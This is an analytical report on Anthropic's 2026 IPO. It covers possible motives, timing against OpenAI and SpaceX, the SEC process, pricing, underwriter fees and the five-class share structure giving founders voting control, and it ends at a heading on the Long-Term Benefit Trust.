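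Companies find it easiest to sell shares when they don't need the money. If Anthropic had waited until growth stalled, investors would have seen the same fixed payments and shrinking cash, and would have paid much less per share. Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion shares at the IPO price of $83 to raise $117.6 billion. It would have needed to issue 2.0 billion at the Series H price of $58.90, and almost 5.9 billion at $20.

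Anthropic also raised more than it had planned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that on November 10 the company was offering 801.4 million shares of its own at $70 to $78, which would have raised $56.1 billion to $62.5 billion. Eight days later it sold about 956 million at $83, for $79.4 billion, not counting any extra shares the underwriters bought. If Anthropic had needed only a fixed sum, it could have sold fewer shares at the higher price. It sold 19% more, which suggests that it wanted as much cash as investors would provide on good terms.

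Anthropic had also used very little of the money it had raised. The totals that Mowshowitz took from the October filing imply that it had used only about $10 billion net in nearly six years. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was not spending its funds quickly, but it is a weaker guide to future spending, since most of the contracts had barely started.

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to need more compute than it had ordered. He read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Such research could use almost any amount of computing capacity. Part of the IPO money may therefore be for contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed, and comparing the money raised with existing obligations would not show this.

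The order of events also complicates the argument. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was preparing for an IPO, before the company signed its main contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Its commitments under leases that had not yet started then grew more than sixfold in six months. So Anthropic began preparing to list before it had taken on most of the costs that the IPO was supposedly needed to cover. Its executives may have foreseen those costs, or they may have felt able to sign larger contracts because they expected to sell shares later in the year. In the second case, the planned IPO also helped cause the commitments.

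### Cash or credit?

According to Epoch AI, other companies had already borrowed nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centers, backed by its promise to make lease payments. A shortage of money for hardware therefore can't be the whole reason for the IPO.

But those loans depended heavily on support from Broadcom and Google, because lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation. A large cash reserve eases some of that concern. With the November money, a lender could work out that Anthropic could meet its payments for about four years even if its sales didn't grow.

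The interest saving could be useful but not enormous. If stronger finances reduced the rate by one percentage point on debt equal to the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June, Anthropic would save up to $3.2 billion in the first year, and less as it repaid the debt. The bigger benefit might be access to more lenders. Broadcom can't keep guaranteeing ever larger deals for one customer, so at some point Anthropic will have to borrow on its own credit. As a listed company, it must publish regular accounts, and lenders can see daily from its share price how investors judge its prospects.

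The private sale in November shows how closely Anthropic's fundraising was tied to its supply of compute. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. All of them, or their parent companies, make chips or rent out computing capacity. They agreed to buy nonvoting shares at the IPO price, but only if the IPO closed. Google's purchase partly fulfilled earlier investment promises, so not all of the $26 billion was newly committed.

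The condition made sense for suppliers because an IPO would raise several times what they were investing, making it more likely that Anthropic could pay for what it had ordered. It would also create a public market for their shares. Their participation is consistent with Anthropic wanting stronger credit, but they may have invested simply because they expected the shares to rise.

### Employees and early investors

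A company can use a direct listing to put its existing shares on an exchange without selling new ones, as Spotify did in 2018 and Coinbase in 2021. Anthropic could have done the same if it had only wanted to let employees and early backers sell. It chose to sell more than a billion new shares, so those holders' wish to sell can't explain the size of the offering.

Existing shareholders supplied only 23.6 million, or 2.9%, of the 825 million shares in the original plan. Anthropic itself supplied all the shares added when it enlarged the sale. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the idea that insiders wanted to cash out.

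The small number of shares sold in November shows that the offering itself wasn't a way for insiders to cash out, but it is weak evidence of how much they wanted the listing. Existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, which stops them from selling for a set time after an IPO. Underwriters want this so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. An employee who wanted to sell would therefore expect to do so months later, in the public market.

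Anthropic could also have raised money without listing, as it did with the Series H in May. But the $117.6 billion was almost twice the size of that round, and most of the firms that invested in May had also invested in February. This suggests that Anthropic sold so many new shares because it needed a very large reserve, and that it chose an IPO over another private round partly because it wanted a public market.

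### Acquisitions, rivals and charity

Anthropic could use listed shares to buy a large software or chip company without using up its cash reserve. But almost every company gains this advantage by listing, so it is a poor explanation of why Anthropic listed in 2026.

Competition explains the date better than computing costs do. Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) presented the June filing as part of a race with OpenAI. A company that lists early can reach investors before they commit their money elsewhere and can influence how they judge the next company. PitchBook predicted that Anthropic's gross margin would become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's offering, and used data on compute to estimate that margin at about 44% in the second quarter. Anthropic then reported 85% for the first half, which gave OpenAI a high figure to match.

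The race was also partly about compute. Forlini quotes Anthropic calling the compute market "intensely competitive", with rivals that include some of the richest technology companies. If OpenAI had raised $100 billion first, it could have used the money to reserve chips and power that Anthropic also wanted. A desire to list early is therefore compatible with the compute explanation and hard to separate from it.

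The founders have pledged much of their wealth to charity, and many employees also donate shares. Rijo reported a $2.0 billion third-quarter charge for matching employees' donations, which suggests that the sums are large. A charity that receives shares in a private company may wait years to sell them. After a listing, it can sell them much more easily once any restrictions end, and the shares have a market price that shows what the gift was worth. The founders can also give away shares without losing control, since their voting power comes mainly from a special share with no financial value.

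Wanting to give to charity probably made the founders more willing to list, but it can't explain why the company needed so much new money. Donors would have gained just as much from a direct listing.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

Anthropic's reports over the next few years should help show whether computing costs explain the decision to list. SEC rules require a newly listed company to keep disclosing how it has used its IPO money until it has used all of it. The disclosure separates acquisitions, debt repayments, working capital and temporary investments, among other uses. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027, which is too early to reveal much about contracts whose payments rise sharply from late 2027.

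| Possible motive | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Paying compute bills | Cash falls steadily as contract payments rise, even while sales grow |
| Borrowing on better terms | Lenders finance new chips at lower rates and without suppliers' guarantees |
| A reserve against weak demand | Most of the money stays in short-term investments while sales cover the bills |
| Cash for employees and early investors | Holders sell heavily as soon as their lock-ups end |
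| Shares for acquisitions | Anthropic buys a large company mainly with shares |
| Charitable giving | Founders and employees donate large blocks of shares soon after they are free to |

None of these signs would be conclusive. Cash could fall because Anthropic found new projects after the IPO, and early investors could sell because the price had risen, even if they had never pressed for a listing. Documents from before the decision would be better evidence. SEC rules required Anthropic to publish its earlier confidential drafts before it began marketing the shares, and the SEC usually releases its correspondence with a company about a month after approving an offering. If the stated purposes changed between the June draft and the final prospectus, while Anthropic's cash and commitments were both growing quickly, the change would help show whether cash or commitments mattered more. Records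 of the board's discussions would be the most direct evidence, but companies rarely publish them unless a lawsuit forces them to.

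## OpenAI, SpaceX and the order of listings

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI had also looked likely to list in 2026, but now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Going first and going second both have advantages, and OpenAI had good reasons to wait, although journalists often called the listings a race.

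### What going first could bring

A company that lists early can sell shares to investors before they spend their money on a rival. Many funds limit how much they hold in one company or industry, so a manager who already owns a lot of Anthropic may have to sell something to buy OpenAI. The problem is more serious than usual because these offerings are so large. In 2021, the previous record year, all US listings together raised $195.2 billion, according to Bloomberg data in The Philadelphia Inquirer. SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised about $180 billion in 2026, including the underwriters' extra shares.

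Investors can also use the first prospectus as a standard for judging the next company, which helps the first company only if its numbers are good. PitchBook expected investors to compare gross margins. Anthropic also published its revenue per dollar of compute and its net revenue retention, and analysts will probably ask OpenAI for all three.

Index funds are a third attraction. They buy the companies in a stock index roughly in proportion to their size, whatever the price. If a $1.5 trillion company joins an index whose companies are worth $28.5 trillion, it makes up 5% of the new total, and a fund tracking the index has to sell 5% of each of its other holdings to buy it. The company that enters first gets these buyers sooner, but the second can expect similar purchases when it joins, and the funds will then sell a little of the first company's stock to buy the second's. Many indexes also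 count only the shares that are free to trade, which makes the initial purchases much smaller.

### What waiting could bring

By waiting, OpenAI can see what public investors will pay for a similar company, which Anthropic had to guess. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that several of Anthropic's investors considered its hoped-for $1.5 trillion valuation unrealistic. One shareholder suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, which would have meant about $55 a share instead of $83.

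Even $83 looked low on the first day. The shares opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News. At $95, the 956 million shares that Anthropic itself initially sold would have raised about $11.5 billion more, although the company might not have found buyers for so many at that price.

Anthropic's prospectus at first gave no total for compute commitments, so reporters published conflicting ones. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments. OpenAI could avoid similar confusion by publishing a total from the start.

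OpenAI risks listing in a weaker market if it waits. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, investors would probably offer much less for OpenAI too.

### SpaceX's IPO

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO by selling a little over 4% of the company at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. The underwriters then used their over-allotment option, the right to buy extra shares at the IPO price, which brought the total to $86.2 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an IPO.

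SpaceX is a poor comparison for an AI developer, because its investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business. Its listing affected Anthropic more directly through the two companies' contracts. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the competing Grok models, but it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and it disclosed the terms in its IPO filing before Anthropic did. Companies preparing to list must describe their important contracts even if their customers would rather keep them private, so Anthropic could not choose when the public learned what it was paying.

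### OpenAI's move from 2026 to 2027

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. It confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork in June, shortly after Anthropic, and within weeks was considering a delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of June 25, attributed this to recent swings in technology stocks. Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) gave another reason: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell on the news, as did those of banks, which had presumably hoped to earn fees.

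In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise", according to CNBC's account of the meeting, cited in Dina (2026). Friar said the money raised in March gave the company flexibility.

Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026 on September 11. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present problems.

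OpenAI's slower sales growth explains the delay better than safety does. OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, so safety can't have been the original reason, at least in the form Altman gave. Anthropic faced the same public alarm and still listed ten weeks later. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, while Anthropic's grew 144%, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged a slowdown in the first half. A prospectus published in the autumn would have encouraged investors to compare the two companies. Nobody at OpenAI gave this as the reason, but Friar came close when she linked the listing date to growth.

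OpenAI looked for more private money instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered in September to value the company at $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. One person told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. EconoTimes, which names no source, puts the September plan at $30 billion and a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than OpenAI had expected, and it cut the plan to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

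On November 4, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026). Two days later, investors paid in the first $11 billion of the new round. OpenAI had not completed the rest by the beginning of December.

OpenAI's sales had stopped growing by then. The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that its revenue had ended November at an annual rate of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo Brockman sent to staff the same day, telling them to put "time-discounted revenue" ahead of measures such as weekly users. The phrase presumably means that a dollar of sales expected soon counts for more than one expected later.

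Brockman also asked staff to plan around six months rather than two years. Six months from the memo is early June 2027, close to the end of OpenAI's expected listing period. Sales in those months are likely to be among the last investors see before deciding whether to buy. Brockman made this connection in the memo, warning of "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" once the company is public.

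### The two companies' accounts

The third quarter of 2026 is the latest period for which both companies' results are known. Anthropic published its figures in an SEC filing, while OpenAI's were leaked. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the revenue figure to a person familiar with the matter, and the Wall Street Journal saw documents showing the losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) combines the two sets of figures.

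| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic (filed, unaudited) | OpenAI (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | -109% |
| Operating result including pay in shares | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |

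The last OpenAI figure adds $2.6 billion of stock-based pay to the company's adjusted figure. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports the $2.6 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. If the adjusted figure also leaves out other costs, the total is too low. Anthropic's loss includes the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud partner, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and treats the partner's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share for some of its partner sales. The choice changes revenue and margins but not the operating loss in dollars.

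It probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. In the first half, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, or 19% of its revenue. Even if all of that had gone to cloud partners, subtracting the same share from third-quarter revenue would leave about $13.7 billion, well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

OpenAI's annualized figures need more caution. In October it reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Deutscher calls the $50 billion a "net" figure, so some of the gap may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. The rate was the same at the end of September as at the end of November, which suggests that the third quarter's strength did not continue into the fourth.

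In November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its private round and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its IPO. Those valuations were about 31 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue and 22 times Anthropic's, so OpenAI's investors paid more for each dollar of sales despite the company's losses. If Anthropic's revenue were only $13.7 billion for the quarter, its multiple would rise to 27 and most of the difference would disappear. OpenAI's valuation is also less reliable, because the company had trouble finding enough investors at that price.

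Anthropic's operations have been generating cash, whereas OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the $122 billion from March would last a little over two and a half years, assuming investors pay all of it in cash. Friar's claim of flexibility was therefore plausible, but OpenAI will need much more money if its payments for chips and data centers rise as Anthropic's are due to.

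### Was it a race?

OpenAI's executives denied that they were racing to list. Friar told staff, "We are running our own race", and Altman said the company felt no pressure to list. They had reason to say this whether or not it was true, because staff and investors could see that Anthropic was likely to list first. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei had cited training costs, not competition over dates. Most of the talk of a race came from journalists such as Landymore, who wrote that the approaching IPOs had heightened the companies' rivalry.

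The dates are more useful evidence. OpenAI probably started preparing its draft filing well before Anthropic's announcement, since such drafts usually take months, although filing in the same month as Anthropic can look like a response. OpenAI then slowed down while Anthropic went ahead, which a company determined to list first would not have done.

OpenAI's plans did not obviously speed up or delay Anthropic's listing either. In August, Anthropic was preparing to file publicly as early as the end of the month, and it could have listed in September. It did not file until October 26, more than six weeks after Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI. Anthropic may have felt less hurry after Altman's decision, but the SEC's review or September's alarm over safety could equally explain the later date.

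SpaceX's IPO had mixed effects on the companies planning to list after it. Its shares traded unevenly over the summer, and CNBC reported that this was one of the things investors watched when weighing OpenAI's prospects. But the IPO left enough money in the market for another large listing. Five months later, Anthropic raised even more and sold its shares above the planned price range.

Anthropic's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November, while OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion round. Anthropic's share sale did not necessarily draw money away from OpenAI. OpenAI had accepted the lower $1.25 trillion valuation by November 6, twelve days before Anthropic priced its shares, and OpenAI's disappointing revenue alone could explain the weak demand. Anthropic's filing may have hurt OpenAI more than the share sale did, because it gave investors a profitable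 quarter to compare with OpenAI's losses.

AI stocks fell when the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's revenue shortfall in December. Because Anthropic listed first, its share price can fall on bad news about OpenAI, whose own shares will not trade on an exchange for months.

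## From the confidential filing to the sale of shares

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 on June 1, 2026, published it on October 26 and closed the IPO on November 20, when it received investors' money. The process took 172 days, and the public could read the prospectus for only the last 25. Strong demand during the last ten days let the company raise the price and the number of shares.

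### The banks and the confidential draft

A company preparing an IPO first chooses lead underwriters. These banks help write the prospectus, check the company's claims, find investors and collect their orders. Other banks join later to reach more investors and share the risk of buying the stock.

PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (June 3, 2026) reported that Anthropic had chosen those two banks to lead the offering and that JPMorgan was also involved. Bloomberg had named the same three banks in March. Lead banks normally work on the draft filing before the company submits it, so Anthropic probably chose them before June.

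US rules let a company submit a draft registration statement confidentially, so SEC staff can review it before competitors and investors see it. The staff send written comments asking for missing or clearer information, and the company replies with a revised draft, often over several rounds. The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment or the price is fair.

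Anthropic could have abandoned the IPO at this stage without having to publish its accounts, so it did have the "option to go public" that it described in June.

### Early meetings with investors

In July, during the confidential review, banks began arranging meetings between Anthropic's executives and prospective investors. *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the bankers wanted to gauge demand before the formal sale. Large institutions can attend such meetings but can't commit to buying shares. The banks learn what price might be realistic, and fund managers get more time to study the company than the final week or so of marketing allows.

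Anthropic was then aiming to list as soon as October, the month Bloomberg had reported in March.

### Why an October listing became impossible

A company that files confidentially must publish its S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, when executives present the company to investors and banks take orders. AllMind explains that a company without a roadshow must publish them at least 15 days before the date it has requested for the SEC to declare the registration effective, which allows the sale to go ahead. The rule gives investors time to read the document before deciding whether to buy.

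Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, so it could not start a roadshow before November 10. Even without a roadshow, it could not have sold shares in October. Trading began 24 days after publication. On the same schedule, it would have had to publish by October 6 to begin trading on October 30, the last trading day of the month.

The age of the accounts also limited the timing of the IPO. Anthropic's June 30 figures would become too old to use on November 12, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* That was only two days after the roadshow could start, so Anthropic needed to add third-quarter figures, which it did on November 2. FutureSearch correctly concluded that the company could not realistically set a price before about November 18 or 19.

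Forecasts in early September were much too optimistic. Traders on Polymarket put the chance of a listing by the end of October at 88.5%, according to AllMind. A listing by then was still possible, because a public filing in the week of September 8 would have allowed a roadshow from September 23.

The reason for the delay is uncertain. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and November 19, but this decline started too late to explain why Anthropic didn't file in September. Anthropic also filed during the decline, so it was evidently not waiting for prices to recover.

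The SEC's review is a more ordinary explanation, since Anthropic had unusual financing to describe and several of its largest suppliers were also shareholders. Unfinished contracts may also have contributed, because it is easier to finish a large contract before publishing a prospectus than to amend the prospectus afterwards. Anthropic made further deals with SpaceX by October, and Broadcom announced the $63 billion chip financing on the day the S-1 came out. The public alarm over AI safety in September could also have made an earlier filing unattractive.

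The delay may have cost Anthropic money. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that, six weeks before the roadshow, people were talking about a valuation close to $2 trillion, about twice what major investors were pushing for by November. Nobody had committed to paying the higher figure, so any loss is impossible to calculate.

### Setting the price range

Companies usually leave the price and number of shares blank in their first public filing, as Anthropic did in October. They add both by amendment once the banks have a better idea of demand.

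Anthropic launched its roadshow on November 10, the first day the rule allowed (Anthropic, 2026). It offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. That range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, counting stock options and other promised shares.

The timing was poor. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections had raised fears of stricter AI regulation, and the Nasdaq had fallen 5.5% the previous week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

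Anthropic's amended filing the same day contained better news. The company's run-rate revenue had risen 14% in about five weeks, from roughly $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October. That was close to the average pace of the third quarter, which made it harder to argue that sales were stalling.

The night before the roadshow, banks received a version of the filing with different terms. Anthropic told them within hours that the pricing details were inaccurate, but did not say how.

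| | Version sent to banks, November 9 | Roadshow terms, November 10 | Final terms, November 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 867 million | 825 million | 980 million |
| Price | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Amount, before extra shares | Up to $69.3 billion | Up to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion |

Parekh relayed a Wall Street theory that the first version looked set to break SpaceX's record. The theory doesn't fit the numbers well, because even $69.3 billion was less than the $75 billion SpaceX had initially raised. Anthropic may have cut its terms at the last minute because of the weak market, or someone may have sent out an old draft.

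### Orders for almost $500 billion

In a large IPO, the lead banks keep an order book, a list of how many shares each investor wants and sometimes the highest price the investor will pay. These orders are not binding. Anthropic stated in its roadshow announcement that it could not accept offers until the SEC declared the registration effective.

By November 12, investors had ordered about six times the shares available, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026). Four days later, orders were close to seven times the supply, and demand was ahead of SpaceX's (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*). Several investors asked for $10 billion or more each, according to a Bloomberg report that 24/7 Wall St. (2026) cited in *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders*. The banks stopped taking orders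 at 4 p.m. on November 17. By then they were telling investors to expect a price at or above the top of the range (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*).

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautioned that investors pad such orders. A fund that wants $1 billion of shares and expects the banks to fill a sixth of each order will ask for $6 billion. If other funds do the same, the order book fills with orders for shares that nobody expects to get, and each fund has a reason to ask for even more.

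Altimeter Capital's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, said the firm had asked for $5 billion of shares, its largest request in 20 years. If the banks had treated every order equally, Altimeter would have received about $800 million. Gerstner had an interest in talking up demand, because his firm had co-led the Series H and already owned Anthropic shares.

Orders for six or seven times the shares on offer are therefore weak evidence of how many shares investors were really willing to buy. The final price is better evidence because investors had to pay it.

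### Shares for individual investors

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, members of the public buying for themselves. Parekh, citing CNBC, put the usual proportion at 5% to 10%. The full 20% of the initial 980 million shares would be 196 million, worth $16.3 billion. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that some individuals in Europe could also take part.

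Retail investors rarely get many shares at the IPO price. Most have to buy once trading starts, often after the price has jumped. A large retail allocation can also help the company, because it adds buyers to a very big sale and spreads ownership among people who may already use its products. But individuals have less time and expertise than funds do to study a long prospectus, and up to $16.3 billion was a lot for them to put into one company in a falling market.

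### How demand changed the terms

On November 18, the SEC declared the registration effective. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, about 6% above the top of its range, and increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million. That day it also filed a short additional registration statement, which took effect immediately under Rule 462(b). The rule lets companies add shares to an offering the SEC has already reviewed.

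At the top of the original range, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion. The final terms raised $17.0 billion more, mostly because Anthropic responded to the demand by selling more shares. The additional 155 million shares, valued at $78 each, account for $12.1 billion of the increase, and the $5 higher price on all 980 million shares accounts for the other $4.9 billion.

The existing holders who sold shares were Anthropic's seven founders, according to NPR. They received an average of $280 million each before fees.

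Shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and rose immediately. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, cited IPO expert Jay Ritter's estimate that the low offering price had cost Anthropic roughly $20 billion, the most for any IPO.

Banks have fairly little reason to push for the highest possible price. If Anthropic had charged $10 more per share, the initial sale would have raised another $9.8 billion. At the same percentage fee, the 22 banks together would have earned only about $66 million of that, while investors, many of them the banks' regular clients, would have paid the whole $9.8 billion. A low price also protects everyone involved from an embarrassing first-day fall. Anthropic could have insisted on a higher price, but with markets so nervous, a failed sale was a real danger.

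### The over-allotment option

The underwriters had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, equal to 15% of the initial sale, at $83 each. Investors often call this over-allotment option a greenshoe.

Underwriters usually sell the additional 15% to investors at the start, before they own those shares. If the price then falls below the IPO price, they buy the shares on the market, which supports the price and earns them a profit because they have already sold the shares for more. If the price rises, they use the option to buy the shares from the company. Without the option, they would have to buy them on the market at a loss.

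Anthropic's shares rose, and the underwriters had used the whole option by November 20, after one day of trading. This brought Anthropic another $12.2 billion.

In *Anthropic IPO*, Dina (2026) reported that a former head of share sales at Bank of America called the use of the option "somewhat opportunistic". One plausible objection is that the banks gave up a way of supporting the price. Once they had bought all the missing shares from Anthropic, they no longer needed to buy any on the market if the price dropped in the following weeks. They could have waited at little risk, since the option already protected them against a rise. Early exercise is common after a strong first day, but here it meant that the option mainly made the sale 15% bigger.

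### What the sale raised

At the closing on November 20, investors paid for their shares and received them. The totals in Anthropic's closing announcement work out as follows:

- 1,127,000,000 shares at $83 brought in $93.5 billion.
- Anthropic sold 1,103,351,354 of those shares, for $91.6 billion.
- The founders sold the other 23,648,646, for just under $2.0 billion.
- Seven suppliers and partners bought 313,253,007 nonvoting shares privately, for $26.0 billion.

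Together, the IPO and the private placement came to $119.5 billion before fees and expenses.

The seven companies had committed to a fixed amount of money, so they got fewer shares at the higher IPO price. At $70, their $26 billion would have bought about 371 million shares. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia planned to invest about $10 billion. Google used its option to invest the same amount, which leaves about $6 billion for AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners combined. By buying privately, all seven avoided competing for shares in an order book where most investors got only a fraction of what they asked for.

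Press reports gave very different totals for the same sale, depending on what they included.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | Shares Anthropic itself initially sold |
| $81.3 billion | Those shares and the founders' |
| $93.5 billion | The whole IPO, with the over-allotment shares |
| $107.3 billion | The initial $81.3 billion and the private placement |
| $119.5 billion | The whole IPO and the private placement |

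Many reports gave the figure as $81.3 billion because they were written on November 18 and 19, before it became public that the underwriters had used their option in full. NPR's "more than $100 billion" adds the $26 billion private placement to that initial sale. NPR compared that total with SpaceX's $75 billion, which overstates Anthropic's lead because the private placement was not part of the IPO.

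Anthropic raised about 8% more than SpaceX, both initially ($81.3 billion against $75 billion) and with the over-allotment shares included ($93.5 billion against $86.2 billion).

### What the banks earned

The underwriters' discount was $0.56122 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's final prospectus. The underwriters therefore bought each of the initial 980 million shares for about $82.44 and sold it for $83, earning $550 million. Anthropic paid $536.7 million of this and the founders paid $13.3 million.

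The fee was 0.68% of the initial sale, almost the same as SpaceX's 0.67%. Banks can charge up to 7% on smaller IPOs, a rate that would have come to $5.7 billion here. They accept much lower percentages on huge sales because the work doesn't grow in proportion to the money raised, and because they compete intensely for such prestigious deals.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each agreed to buy 20.5% of the initial shares and earned about $113 million. JPMorgan and Citigroup each took 10% and earned an estimated $55 million, according to Chittum (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*. The other 18 banks shared the remaining 39%.

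Anthropic's banks earned roughly $200,000 less than the $550.2 million that banks earned on Visa's IPO in 2008. Chittum suggested that the over-allotment option could push the total fee above Visa's, but the prospectus assigns no fee to those shares.

*Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Wang and Vinn, 2026) reported that some bankers, despite the fees, complained privately that the process was unlike any they had worked on. It was known internally as Project Lantern. The banks learned only shortly before the pricing how many shares they would underwrite, and therefore roughly how much they would earn.

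Anthropic also limited banks to four-person teams and barred those bankers from working for OpenAI for six months, according to Dina's account of the Reuters story. Small teams make leaks less likely, and the ban made it harder for bankers to take what they had learned about Anthropic to its main competitor. The ban was over by early December if it began with the appointments reported in June. If it instead began when Anthropic priced its shares, the bankers can't work for OpenAI until mid-May 2027, when most of OpenAI's planned listing window will have passed.

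## Who controls the listed company

A company owned by seven Anthropic co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so the investors who bought 1.1 billion shares in the IPO can decide an election or a merger only if the founders fail to agree among themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the board.

### The five classes of shares

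Companies that give their founders extra votes usually do it with two classes of shares. Anthropic described five in its S-1.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | The public, the founders and other investors |
| N | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google |
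| T | Elects most of the directors, with no vote on general matters | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote | None | The founders' company, which has the only share |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

The founders' Class F share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so issuing more Class A shares would only divide the remaining 49.9% among more shares. All the Class A shares together were worth roughly $700 billion to $800 billion at the IPO price. Someone who bought all of them, including the founders' own, would still lose any vote in which the founders used the Class F share against them.

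The founders also vote as ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, put each founder's holding before the IPO at about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven founders hold almost a fifth of the class, so they have nearly 60% of the general vote if they all vote the same way.

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders' pressure. A month later, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, which resembled one at the software company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).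 Private investors therefore gave up much of their influence shortly before the public could buy shares.

The founders' company has seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of members decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control it. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

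### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

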